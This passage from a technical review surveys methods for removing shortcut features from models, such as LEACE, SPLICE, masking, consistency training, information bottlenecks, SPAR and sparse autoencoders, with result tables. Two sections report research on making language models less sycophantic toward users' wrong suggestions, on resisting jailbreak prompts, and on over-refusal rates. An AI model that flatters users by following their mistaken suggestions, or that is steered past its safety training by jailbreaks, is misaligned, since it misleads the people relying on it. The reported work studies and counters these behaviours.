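LEACE doesn't use a probe, but it can still remove information the task needs. It removes the difference between the groups' average representations, and if most nurses in the data are women, part of the average difference between women and men is the difference between nurses and surgeons.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and that 90 percent of the nurses and 10 percent of the surgeons are women. A perfect linear score gives every nurse 1 and every surgeon 0, so women average 0.9 and men 0.1. LEACE requires the two averages to be equal. The simplest way to arrange that is to lower every woman's score by 0.8:

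| | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 1 | 0.2 |
| Male nurse | 1 | 1 |
| Female surgeon | 0 | −0.8 |
| Male surgeon | 0 | 0 |

Female nurses and male surgeons, who make up most of the data, used to be a full point apart and are now 0.2 apart. With any noise in the scores, a linear classifier will start to confuse them. He, Li and colleagues prove the general result. When the label and the feature are associated and the representation carries any linear task signal, a developer can hide the feature from linear classifiers overall or among examples with the same label, but not both.

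For most shortcuts, the second is the better choice. In Matton and colleagues' setting, the output of a model that uses only job duties is independent of gender among people with the same job, but correlates with gender over the whole dataset. Under Veitch and colleagues' analysis, this is the case where the label shaped the text. Erasing gender overall enforces the condition for the other case.

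He, Li and colleagues changed LEACE to equalise the averages separately for each label, and tried both versions on chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the feature to erase was a chest tube, a common treatment for that condition. The figures are for RAD-DINO, a medical image model. The first two rows give the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive image above a random negative one. The last row gives the same chance for their strongest attempt to detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

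| | No erasure | LEACE | LEACE within each label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The within-label version avoided three-quarters of the loss for linear classifiers and hid the tube about as poorly as the other version. The association here is unusually strong, since 88 percent of the images with a tube also show a collapsed lung. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly associated, the advantage wasn't statistically significant overall and appeared only for the strongly associated pairs. These are all image models, and it would be useful to run the same comparison on fine-tuned language models.

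Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, limit the side effects of erasure. Their method, SPLICE, erases a feature without changing the covariance between the representation and the task label. They also prove that preserving this covariance often makes no difference. If the developer trains a new linear classifier after the erasure, without penalizing its weights, LEACE, SAL and SPLICE lead to identical predictions, because they delete the same directions and the new classifier compensates for any other differences between them. On the X-rays, He, Li and colleagues found differences of at most 0.009 between LEACE and SPLICE when they retrained the classifier.

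The choice matters when the final layer stays fixed, as it usually does in a large language model. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word. They wanted to erase stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, and keep facts, such as a waitress being a woman. The table shows the factor by which the odds of "he" are multiplied when a profession's stereotype or factual score rises by one unit. A factor of 1 means the score has no influence.

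| Model | Erasure | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods removed the influence of stereotypes, and even reversed it slightly. SPLICE kept more of the factual influence in general, but in Llama 2 that influence grew by half, so preserving a covariance evidently doesn't preserve behaviour. On a test of which profession a pronoun refers to, SPLICE did better than the other erasers in two of three Llama models. Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. They also tried it on a fine-tuned BERT, where it did better than LEACE when gender and profession were strongly correlated in training. They tested that model only on data without the correlation,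 so the experiment doesn't show how much SPLICE reduced in-domain accuracy.

### Losing a feature that adds nothing

So far the harm has come from removing something the task needs, on purpose or by accident. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, show that removing a completely redundant feature can also reduce a model's accuracy, even when nothing else is removed with it.

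In their example, the right answer is *y* = 2*z*₁ + 2*z*₂, and the shortcut is *s* = *z*₁ + α*z*₂, where α is a fixed number. Since *s* is computed from *z*₁ and *z*₂, it adds no information. The only training example has *z*₁ = 1, *z*₂ = 0, *s* = 1 and *y* = 2. Many sets of weights fit it, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, as gradient descent tends to do.

- Without *s*, the model learns the weights [2, 0] and predicts 2*z*₁.
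- With *s*, it is cheaper to share the work. The model gives *z*₁ a weight of 1 and *s* a weight of 1, so it predicts *z*₁ + *s*, which equals 2*z*₁ + α*z*₂.

The training data contain no information about the weight of *z*₂. The first model sets it to 0, and the second in effect sets it to α. The true weight is 2, so α is closer than 0 whenever it lies between 0 and 4. In that range, removing the shortcut raises the error on inputs where *z*₂ varies. If α is −2, removing it lowers that error.

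The general rule has the same shape. Let θ hold the true weights, β the weights that produce *s*, Π the projection onto the directions that the training data cover, and Σ the average of *zz*ᵀ over the test data. The model gives the shortcut the weight

*w* = θᵀΠβ / (1 + βᵀΠβ)

Define *U*(*a*, *b*) = *a*ᵀ(*I* − Π)Σ(*I* − Π)*b*, which measures how far two sets of weights agree on the directions that training missed. Removing *s* raises the test error exactly when θᵀΠβ and *U*(β, θ) have the same sign and

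|*w*| < 2 |*U*(β, θ)| / *U*(β, β)

In words, the shortcut is worth keeping if it agrees with the target on the unseen directions as it did on the seen ones, and the model doesn't rely on it too heavily. In the example, *w* is 1 and the right-hand side is 4/|α|, which again gives the range from 0 to 4.

Whether removing a shortcut raises the error depends on Σ, so the effect can differ between groups of people in the same test set. The relationship between the shortcut and the label isn't enough to predict the effect. Khani and Liang prove that removal can raise or lower the error even when the two are independent in both the training and the test data. In their analysis, scarce data make removal risky, whereas Makar and colleagues argued that scarce data are a reason to suppress a shortcut. Which effect is larger depends on what the shortcut implies about the inputs that training didn't cover.

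They trained a small network on 1,000 labelled photographs of celebrities to predict whether the person was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the shortcut. The last column shows their remedy, explained below. All figures are averages over 50 runs.

| Group | Share of data (%) | With shortcut (%) | Without (%) | Without, self-trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 83.5 | 82.5 | 83.2 |
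| Neither | 52.0 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 |
| Earrings only | 3.4 | 33.3 | 59.1 | 58.7 |
| Lipstick only | 28.8 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 84.8 |
| Both | 15.8 | 95.0 | 84.1 | 85.2 |

Removing the shortcut lowered overall accuracy by one point and raised accuracy for the worst-off group by 26 points, which is a typical trade-off. The largest drop in any group was 11 points, among people wearing both.

The second test used 500 labelled Wikipedia comments for the task of detecting toxic ones. The shortcuts were 17 identity terms such as "gay" and "Chinese". Removing them lowered accuracy from 90.1 to 89.0 percent. The gap between the identity terms with the highest and lowest accuracy shrank from 70 points to 28 on toxic comments, and from 20.5 to 1.8 on harmless ones. But on comments that contained "gay", the model became 40 points less accurate when the comment was toxic and 19 points more accurate when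 it was harmless.

Removing one shortcut can also increase a model's reliance on another. In the linear setting, a model with two similar shortcuts might give each a weight of 2/3. Removing one raises the other's weight to 1. In the photographs, removing the hair-colour feature from the model lowered accuracy on the earrings-only group from 37.0 to 33.3 percent.

Khani and Liang's remedy is self-training. The model with the shortcut labels a large set of unlabelled examples, and a second model, trained without the shortcut, learns from those labels and the original ones. In the linear example, the second model gets enough inputs with different values of *z*₂ to learn the weights [2, α] directly. It then makes the same predictions as the first model, and tampering with *s* cannot change them. On the photographs, self-training recovered 0.7 of the lost point and kept nearly all of the gain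 for the worst group, but it used 50,000 extra unlabelled pictures that the model with the shortcut was not trained on.

On the comments, it recovered about half of the loss, reaching 89.6 percent. Khani and Liang think some of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because certain comments are insulting only when they contain a particular identity term. Joshi and colleagues would call the term necessary in those comments and irrelevant in the others. Some labels were also biased. For example, one comment was marked toxic for stating that a user is gay. A model that ignores identity terms will disagree with those labels too.

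The models in these tests were small and had very little labelled data. In a further test on pairs of handwritten digits, the gap between the models with and without the shortcut narrowed as the training set grew, because more data leaves fewer directions unseen. A model fine-tuned on all of MNLI should therefore lose less from removing a shortcut than one fine-tuned on a few hundred examples.

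## Can a training objective suppress shortcuts and keep the task signal?

A training objective can suppress a shortcut and keep the task signal, but only if some part of the method distinguishes the two. In the clearest success on the standard datasets, masking suspicious words raised BERT's accuracy on HANS by six points without lowering its accuracy on MNLI. The methods in this section add a penalty to the training loss rather than erasing a feature. The penalty discourages the model from depending on certain words or from keeping too much information about the input.

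### Masking the words that decide the answer

Where reweighting discounts the examples a shortcut can solve, Li and colleagues keep them at full weight and try to take away only the shortcut. Their method, divergence-based regularization (DBR), has four steps:

1. Fine-tune BERT in the ordinary way and find the three words in each training example that contribute most to its prediction.
2. Train a small bias-only model that sees only those three words, and measure how confidently it predicts the label.
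3. Mask the three words with a probability that rises with that confidence.
4. Train a new BERT on the original examples, with a penalty if its predictions change when the words are masked.

The first step uses integrated gradients, a standard way of dividing a prediction among the words of the input. Let *x* hold the word vectors, *x*₀ a blank input of all zeros, and *f* the probability that the model gives to the true label. The contributions are

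*g* = (*x* − *x*₀) · (1/*m*) Σₖ ∇*f*( *x*₀ + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *x*₀) )

The sum runs over the model's gradients at *m* small steps from the blank input to the real one. The gradient at the real input alone can mislead, because it is close to zero when the model is certain. Each word's score is the length of its vector of contributions.

Li and colleagues measure the bias-only model's confidence by the variance of its output probabilities. With three labels, probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have a variance of 0.24, equal probabilities have a variance of 0, and complete certainty gives 0.33. They rescale the variances within each training batch so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. In a batch whose variances range from 0 to 0.33, the example with a variance of 0.24 gets a score of 0.72, so each of its three words has a 72 percent chance of being masked. The method randomly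 chooses which words to mask again in every pass through the data.

The final loss is

ordinary loss on the original text + λ · JSD(*p*, *p*′)

where *p* and *p*′ are the new model's predictions for the original and the masked text. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of *p* and *p*′ from their midpoint. It is zero when the two predictions agree. Li and colleagues set λ to 1.5 for MNLI and QQP and to 3 for FEVER.

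The model can reduce this penalty by becoming more confident on the masked text, which requires it to use the remaining words, or by becoming less confident on the original text. The trained models did at least some of the latter, since they were less confident overall than ordinary BERT. In that respect, DBR resembles confidence regularization.

### Selective and indiscriminate masking

Li and colleagues also tested a version that skips the confidence estimate and masks the top three words in every example.

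| Training | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | FEVER (%) | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 (%) | QQP (%) | PAWS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Selective masking | 84.5 | 68.6 | 86.4 | 59.2 | 90.7 | 41.8 |
| Masking every example | 83.9 | 67.4 | 85.4 | 55.1 | 90.3 | 41.2 |

Selective masking avoided the trade-off on MNLI and FEVER, and its loss of 0.3 points on QQP is small enough to be noise. It beat indiscriminate masking in every column of the paper's table, but only by about a point or less except on FEVER-Symmetric, where indiscriminate masking gained nothing. The paper doesn't report the spread across runs.

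The gain on PAWS is smaller than other methods achieved. Example reweighting reached 57.4 percent there but only 85.2 on QQP, and learned-mixin reached 56.8 and 86.6. Confidence regularization fell in between, at 43.0 and 89.0. So the methods that gained most on PAWS also lost most in-domain. All of these PAWS scores are below the roughly 69 percent a model would get by always answering "different", and Li and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for each label, so it isn't clear how much any of the models learned about word order.

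The comparison with confidence regularization on HANS is also less favourable to DBR than it looks. Li and colleagues took the figures for reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization from Utama and colleagues' work on unknown biases, where the methods did not target a known shortcut. When confidence regularization targeted word overlap, it scored 69.1 percent on HANS with no loss on MNLI. That is about the same as DBR, which has the advantage of not needing the shortcut to be named in advance.

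### Influential words can be the right words

Integrated gradients find the words that influence a prediction, which may be the words the model should rely on. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, so they mask selectively, but their confidence estimate doesn't solve the problem. In their example, a bias-only model could confidently predict a film review's label from the word "excellent", so the method would probably mask the word.

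The words it selected on MNLI show the same difficulty. The words most closely tied to "contradiction" were "not", "no" and "never", and the word most closely tied to "entailment" was "the". Negation is a necessary feature in Joshi and colleagues' sense. If the hypothesis is "The differential will not grow", masking "not" removes the reason for the label, yet the penalty still pushes the model to give the same answer. MNLI accuracy didn't fall, so the harm was limited, but none of the test sets measures whether the model still responds correctly when a negation is added or removed.

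The selection step may also leak the label. The bias-only model was 97 percent accurate on MNLI from three words, while BERT scores 84.5 percent on new examples with the whole text. The bias-only model was tested on training examples, and the three words were chosen using gradients for the true label from a model that had already trained on those examples. If the bias-only model is confident about nearly everything, selective masking is close to masking every example, which might explain why the two versions score so similarly.

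A method built around single words helps on HANS, which is slightly surprising because the shortcut there is a relation between two sentences. It may help because masking a shared word in one sentence also reduces the overlap between the two.

### Consistency when a person names the cue

A similar penalty can work without a search for influential words if a person decides what the model should ignore. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used this approach to make language models less likely to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion. They recorded a model's own answer *y* to a plain question, inserted a suggestion such as "I like answer A" into the question, and fine-tuned the model to give *y* anyway. The loss for each example is

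−log *p*(*y* | question with the suggestion)

The training questions came from three datasets, with suggestions that were always wrong, and the models were tested on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Training made four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash follow wrong suggestions less often without lowering their accuracy on MMLU questions without suggestions. In the two 27-billion-parameter models, that accuracy rose by about two standard errors. Training on answers from an older model worked less well, probably because those answers were worse.

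However, a model that ignores users' suggestions may lose information about the answer, because real users are often right. Testing on plain questions can't detect this loss, since they contain no suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) measured it in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) with four consistency methods, including the one above. Some of the others match the model's internal activity instead of its answers. The suggestion was wrong in 80 percent of the training questions.

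The researchers then took questions that a model got wrong without a suggestion and added a suggestion of either the correct answer or a different wrong one. Before training, the models followed each kind of suggestion on more than half of these questions. Training reduced both rates by about the same amount. On the main test set, no method lowered accuracy on questions without a suggestion by more than five points, so testing only those questions and questions with wrong suggestions would have missed most of the damage.

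Two further results suggest that the models learned something narrower than "ignore suggestions". Every training suggestion came before the question, and the effect was usually much weaker when the suggestion came after the answer options. With the answer-matching method described above, Llama followed wrong suggestions at the very end of the prompt more often than before training. Gupta and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma on its own answers with no suggestions at all and still got two-thirds of the reduction on the main test, so much of the benefit in that model did not come from training for consistency.

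### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck needs neither a list of words nor a person to name the cue. It limits how much a model's representation *Z* can hold about the input *X*, on the theory that a model with little room will keep only what it needs to predict the label *Y*. Training minimises

β · *I*(*X*; *Z*) − *I*(*Z*; *Y*)

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and β is the price of each unit of information kept.

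Neither term is practical to compute for a large network. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2021), in *Variational Information Bottleneck for Effective Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, therefore use a variational form, which replaces both terms with quantities that are easy to estimate:

β · E[ KL( *p*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *r*(*z*) ) ] + E[ −log *q*(*y* | *z*) ]

Here a small network turns BERT's sentence representation into a mean and a variance for each of *K* numbers. During training, the classifier *q* receives only a random draw *z* from those distributions, so a larger variance means more noise and less information. At test time it receives the means. The second term is the ordinary classification loss.

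The first term compares the distribution of *z* for each input with a reference distribution *r* that is the same for every input. If the two always match, *z* is pure noise and costs nothing. A number with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, compared with a standard normal reference, costs about 2.3 nats (3.3 bits). Minimising this term also limits *I*(*X*; *Z*), because

E[ KL( *p*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *r*(*z*) ) ] = *I*(*X*; *Z*) + KL( *p*(*z*) ‖ *r*(*z*) )

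and the last term can't be negative.

### Why compression can't recognise a shortcut

The objective includes the input and the label but nothing about how their relationship might change. A shortcut that predicts the label in training therefore counts as useful information, and compression may even remove it last.

In the earlier 80/90 example, the task signal is right 80 percent of the time and the shortcut 90 percent. Each is a balanced yes-or-no feature, so storing either one takes one bit. The shortcut provides 0.53 bits of information about the label and the task signal provides 0.28, so a model with room for one bit does better in training by keeping the shortcut. Once the model has the shortcut, storing the task signal takes another 0.83 bits and adds only about 0.1 bits of information about the label. If the model must either keep or drop each feature entirely, raising β makes it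 drop the task signal first.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, by contrast, suggest that a model needs many superficial features to match the performance of a few deep ones, so the deep ones would take less information to store. This could be true of some text datasets, but it isn't true in general. *Tackling Distribution Shifts in Task-Oriented Communication with Information Bottleneck* (2024) gives Colored MNIST as a counterexample, since a digit's colour takes less information to store than its shape. In *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021) trained bottleneck networks on that dataset and found that which feature the networks discarded (colour, digit or style) depended on the architecture.

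Federici and colleagues prove that a model has to discard some information that is predictive in training if the relationship between input and label changes at test time. Discarding the wrong information can make the problem worse, though. To choose correctly, the objective needs another variable, such as a label *E* for the source of each example. One option is to penalise

*I*(*Y*; *E* | *Z*)

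which is zero if knowing the source adds nothing to what *Z* already reveals about the label. Suppose the shortcut is right 90 percent of the time in one source and 70 percent in another. A representation that holds only the shortcut then implies different label probabilities in the two sources, so the penalty is positive. A representation that holds only a stable task signal incurs no penalty if the labels are equally common in both sources. If the shortcut is equally reliable in every training source, however, this penalty can't detect it either.

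*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) combines compression with a similar requirement. It proves that the resulting classifier gives shortcut features no weight, assuming, among other things, that the stable features seen in training overlap enough with those seen at test.

### Bottleneck fine-tuning in practice

Despite this limit, compression can help when training data are scarce, because a model then picks up many accidental correlations that a bottleneck can remove. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 6,000 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested it on 15 sets of sentence pairs. Two sets come from SNLI and four from MNLI, so each average below includes some sets from the training corpus.

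| Training data | In-domain accuracy, BERT (%) | In-domain accuracy, with bottleneck (%) | Average gain over 15 test sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, 6,000 examples | 80.9 | 81.3 | 5.5 |
| MNLI, 6,000 examples | 73.1 | 74.2 | 3.8 |

Both kinds of accuracy rose, but results varied widely between test sets. After training on MNLI, accuracy rose by 16.8 points on one test set and fell by 4.8 on another. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues chose the settings separately for each test set, using labelled development data from it, so part of the gain comes from tuning on the new distribution. Tuning probably doesn't explain all of the gain, since a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights raised accuracy by only about one point on average.

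The bottleneck also made a known shortcut harder to recover. The researchers froze each trained encoder and fitted a new classifier that saw only the hypothesis. On SNLI's development set, this classifier scored 53.7 percent with ordinary BERT and 36.7 percent with the bottleneck. Guessing would score about 33 percent. Adding noise to a representation makes most features harder to recover, so this result doesn't show that the bottleneck targeted the shortcut.

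The in-domain benefit shrank as the training data grew. On MNLI it fell from 3.7 points with 200 examples to 1.1 points with 6,000, and on Yelp reviews it had become a 0.5-point loss by 6,000. Setting β too high also hurt because the representation then kept too little information to separate the labels. None of these experiments used the full training sets, on which models learn the word-overlap shortcut most thoroughly.

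More recently, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Memorization Barriers in LLM Code Fine-Tuning via Information Bottleneck*, applied the idea to larger models that write code. They argue that a pretrained model has often already memorised much of the fine-tuning data, which makes it hard to learn anything more general from that data. Their method fine-tunes with the ordinary loss plus a bottleneck penalty on one of the network's middle layers. The table shows results for the seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder on human-written problems in Verilog, a hardware description language.

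| Training | Solved on one attempt (%) | Solved at least once in ten (%) | Solved all ten times (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 44.2 | 24.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 42.6 | 57.8 | 27.6 |
| With bottleneck | 52.0 | 55.8 | 48.1 |

The bottleneck raised single-attempt accuracy by more than nine points but slightly reduced the share of problems that the model could solve at all. Its main effect here was to make the model solve reliably what it had previously solved only some of the time. On machine-written problems and on a Python benchmark, both measures improved. (The paper also tests CodeLlama, but some of those figures can't be right, because the share of problems solved at least twice in ten attempts is higher than the share solved at least once.)

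Wang and colleagues say the bottleneck removes "spurious" features, by which they mean memorised details that don't help prediction. A shortcut like word overlap does help prediction in training, and none of their tests includes examples where relying on such a cue gives the wrong answer. The results therefore support compression as a remedy for memorisation, which is a different problem from the reliance on shortcuts that HANS and PAWS test. Simply deleting the most memorised tenth of the training data also raised single-attempt accuracy, although the best amount to delete varied between models.

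### Ignoring distant text only where it adds nothing

In *Learning When Not to Listen*, Zhu, He and colleagues (2026) choose more carefully where to apply a consistency penalty. Their method, SPAR, applies to pretraining, where a language model learns to predict each next token. In a long document, irrelevant text thousands of tokens earlier can change a prediction even when the last few sentences are enough to determine it. SPAR penalises such changes only for tokens that can be predicted from the nearby text.

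To find those tokens, the method computes the probability of the correct next token twice, once from the full context (*p*_full) and once from only the most recent tokens (*p*_short). The penalty applies if both of these conditions hold:

- *p*_short ≥ τ₁
- log *p*_full − log *p*_short ≤ τ₂

where τ₁ and τ₂ are fixed thresholds. Suppose they are 0.5 and 0.1. A token with a probability of 0.80 from the nearby text and 0.84 from the full text passes, since the difference in logs is 0.05. A token that goes from 0.60 to 0.95 fails because the distant text helps a great deal. A token with a probability of 0.05 either way also fails, since nothing in the nearby text settles it.

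For the tokens that pass, SPAR shuffles chunks of the distant text and adds

λ · KL( prediction with the original text ‖ prediction with the shuffled text )

to the ordinary loss. It treats the prediction from the original text as a fixed target, so the model can't reduce this penalty by becoming less confident there, as it can under DBR.

The second condition is closely related to the unavoidable increase in log loss described earlier. The average of log *p*_full − log *p*_short over tokens estimates that increase, with the distant text treated as the shortcut and the nearby text as the task signal. SPAR therefore trains for invariance only where the estimated increase is close to zero.

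Zhu and colleagues continued pretraining five models with and without SPAR, using equal computing power. They tested them on RULER, a set of 13 tasks that involve finding and combining information in long texts. Two controls kept the penalty but changed which tokens received it. One chose the same number of tokens at random, and the other applied the penalty to every token after the shuffled text.

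| Model | Gain with SPAR (points) | Random tokens | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2.15 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 3.38 | 1.56 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.69 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| GPT2-XL | 3.43 | 1.55 | 0.85 |

Selection more than doubled the gain in every model. This is better evidence for selectivity than DBR's comparison, because the random control separates the effect of token choice from that of the amount of regularization. However, the improvement for the three-billion-parameter Qwen model is tiny.

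On the tokens that passed both conditions, loss rose by only 0.019 with the original text and fell by 0.063 with altered text. In models of up to one billion parameters trained from scratch, average accuracy on ten general benchmarks rose by 2.1 points. Accuracy fell on two of them, by 1.8 points on questions about social situations and by 0.3 points on a test of pronouns.

However, SPAR would not fix a model that relies on word overlap. If a distant cue predicts the next token in training, *p*_full is much higher than *p*_short and the method leaves the cue alone. If the cue is in the nearby text, the method treats it as good evidence. SPAR can keep ordinary performance high because it suppresses only text that doesn't help in training, but a shortcut is a problem because it does help there. Zhu and colleagues also didn't test the method in task fine-tuning.

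### What each selector must know

The four approaches differ mainly in how they decide what to suppress, and each makes a characteristic mistake.

| Method | What its selector must know | What happens when it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DBR | Which influential words would mislead the model on other data | The model learns to disregard words that the answer depends on, such as "not" |
| Consistency training | Which text in a prompt has no bearing on the answer | The model loses the benefit of correct suggestions |
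| Information bottleneck | Whether the shortcut takes more information to store than the task signal | The model keeps a simple shortcut and drops the task signal |
| SPAR | Whether distant text improves a prediction | The model ignores distant evidence, or keeps a distant shortcut |

A selector can also miss a shortcut, and the model may then rely on it more heavily, as *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) notes. Missing an opportunity for harmless suppression is less serious. On a balanced set of answer tokens, 98.8 percent of the tokens that SPAR selected were predictable from nearby text, but it found only 61.3 percent of all such tokens. The ordinary loss still applies to the tokens it misses, so this caution gives up some robustness but puts little of the task signal at risk.

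Correct labels don't guarantee that training will reduce only the influence of wrong suggestions either. Gupta and colleagues used them in a version of consistency training that kept the model's own answer when it was right, replaced a wrong answer when the suggestion was correct, and discarded the remaining examples. In Gemma, correct suggestions still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones, and the model became less resistant to wrong suggestions than with the original method. They also tried shifting the training targets toward each suggestion by the amount Bayes' rule would imply if suggestions were right 80 percent of the time, but this was no more selective. *Making Bias Non-predictive* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had more success with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, using suggestions that were correct half the time. According to Gupta and colleagues,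 those models kept their performance when the suggestion was right.

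## Can unwanted features be suppressed inside large language models?

Researchers can suppress some unwanted features and habits inside large language models with little loss on general benchmarks, but wanted behaviour often weakens too, and some prompts bring the unwanted behaviour back. The methods of 2025 and 2026 take two broad approaches. One changes the model's internal activity to reduce an unwanted feature's influence. The other artificially switches on the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, so that the weights don't have to change to produce it. Few of the experiments compare in-domain accuracy with that of an ordinary fine-tuned model, so their benchmark scores provide limited evidence about the trade-off.

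### Sparse autoencoders

Linear erasure removes whatever correlates with a labelled attribute. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds features without labels. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite a model's activity at one layer as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Let *x* be the list of numbers that the model passes from one layer to the next for a single token. The SAE computes

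*z* = ReLU(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dz*

where ReLU turns negative values into zero, each entry of *z* is the strength of one feature, and *x̂* is the SAE's reconstruction of *x*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *Dz*‖² + λ · Σ *zᵢ*

The squared term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the sum penalizes every active feature, so few are active. One SAE for layer 19 of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model turns 4,096 numbers into 65,536 features. If a feature represents only one thing, a researcher can set it to zero and leave everything else unchanged.

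A standard test called spurious correlation removal, which *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes, checks how cleanly this works. Researchers train a linear classifier on biographies in which the professors are men and the nurses are women. They set the SAE features most closely tied to gender to zero, then measure how well the classifier tells the professions apart. The score is

(*A*_after − *A*_before) / (*A*_best − *A*_before)

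where *A*_best is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 60 to 81 percent and the best possible is 95, the score is 0.6. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, reports higher scores than a standard SAE on a small Pythia model. But the test uses balanced data and leaves out accuracy on the original biased data, where gender still predicts profession. An SAE could score a perfect 1 while the classifier lost all the in-domain accuracy that gender had supplied.

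### Extra features on unfamiliar inputs

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to study how unfamiliar text affects a model's internals. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on short stories without typos, then tested it on stories with typos. When every word had a typo, layer 6 activated nearly 30 percent more features than on clean text.

Llama 3.1 showed a similar pattern. As the researchers added typos to MMLU exam questions, more features became active and accuracy fell. With typos in 5 percent of the words, accuracy dropped from 66.7 to 51.0 percent. The size of this first drop is puzzling, because GPT-4o mini lost seven points with typos in 5 percent of the words and only six more at 75 percent. The extra features may contribute to the errors, but typos also destroy information, and these measurements don't separate the two effects.

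A more direct test is to suppress the extra activity and see whether accuracy recovers. Suresh and colleagues did this in two steps:

1. Run clean text through the model and average its SAE features at layer 19.
2. Train LoRA adapters in the earlier layers to reduce the squared difference between the features of noisy text and that average.

They tried it on Spoken-SQuAD, in which a model answers questions about passages transcribed by speech-recognition software, often with misspelled or wrong words. Each noisy passage has a clean original. They trained on 5,000 pairs and tested on 5,351 items, counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly.

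| Passages | Original Llama 3.1 (%) | After alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy transcripts | 49.45 | 58.33 |
| Clean text | 59.97 | 67.88 |

Scores rose on both clean and noisy text, with no apparent trade-off, but the gap between them barely changed, from 10.5 points to 9.6. If the adapters had mainly cancelled the effect of the noise, the noisy score should have moved much closer to the clean one. Most of the gain is common to both scores, and could come from something as simple as phrasing answers in a way that exact matching accepts. The table also has no ordinary LoRA model fine-tuned on the same 5,000 pairs, so it doesn't show whether alignment would keep the in-domain accuracy that ordinary fine-tuning achieves.

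Suresh and colleagues also used alignment for safety. They brought the internal features of jailbreak prompts, which get around a model's safety training, closer to those of similar prompts that the model refuses. The model then refused most new jailbreak prompts. Its MMLU accuracy was only 0.09 percent lower than the original model's. It wrongly refused 3.0 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, down from 3.5 percent, so it had not just learned to refuse more of everything. The paper doesn't report these checks for the Spoken-SQuAD model.

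The same SAE features can help choose training data. Suresh and colleagues give each input an "energy" score:

*F*(*x*) = ‖*x* − *Dz*‖² / *s* + Σ *zᵢ* · log((1 − *pᵢ*) / *pᵢ*)

Here *s* is the SAE's typical reconstruction error and *pᵢ* is how often feature *i* is active on ordinary data. A feature that is active 1 percent of the time has a weight of about 4.6, and one that is active half the time has a weight of zero, so the score is high for inputs with rare features or poor reconstructions. The researchers fine-tuned the small GPT-2 on text with typos. At layer 6, examples in the top 30 percent by energy gave a final loss more than 3 percent lower than examples in the bottom 10 percent. In the middle layers, examples with moderate scores tended to work best.

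None of this would likely help with the word-overlap shortcut. HANS contains ordinary words without typos, and overlap is common in the training data, so the shortcut need not activate any unusual feature. Making a model's activity resemble its activity on typical training examples would probably preserve the shortcut, because those examples contain it.

### Separate adapters for groups of features

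Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, let the user's instructions turn groups of features up or down. Their models combine text, images and sound. One task is to classify a film's genre from its plot summary and poster, where the plot is the task signal and the poster's colours and lettering are shortcuts. FiLoRA gives each group of features its own LoRA adapter, and a small network reads the instruction and sets a gate between 0 and 1 for each adapter:

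*W*′ = *W* + Σ_*g* gate_*g*(instruction) · Δ*W*_*g*

*W* is a frozen weight matrix of the original model and Δ*W*_*g* is the adapter for group *g*. To make the gates respond, training uses the true genre as the target answer when the instruction favours the plot, and another model's guess from the poster's appearance when the instruction favours the poster. Across the three classification datasets, these guesses match the true labels on 59 to 68 percent of examples.

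Unlike a fixed predictor, this design could in principle let a user turn the shortcut on where it is reliable and off everywhere else, and so avoid choosing between robustness and in-domain accuracy. The user would still have to know where the shortcut is reliable.

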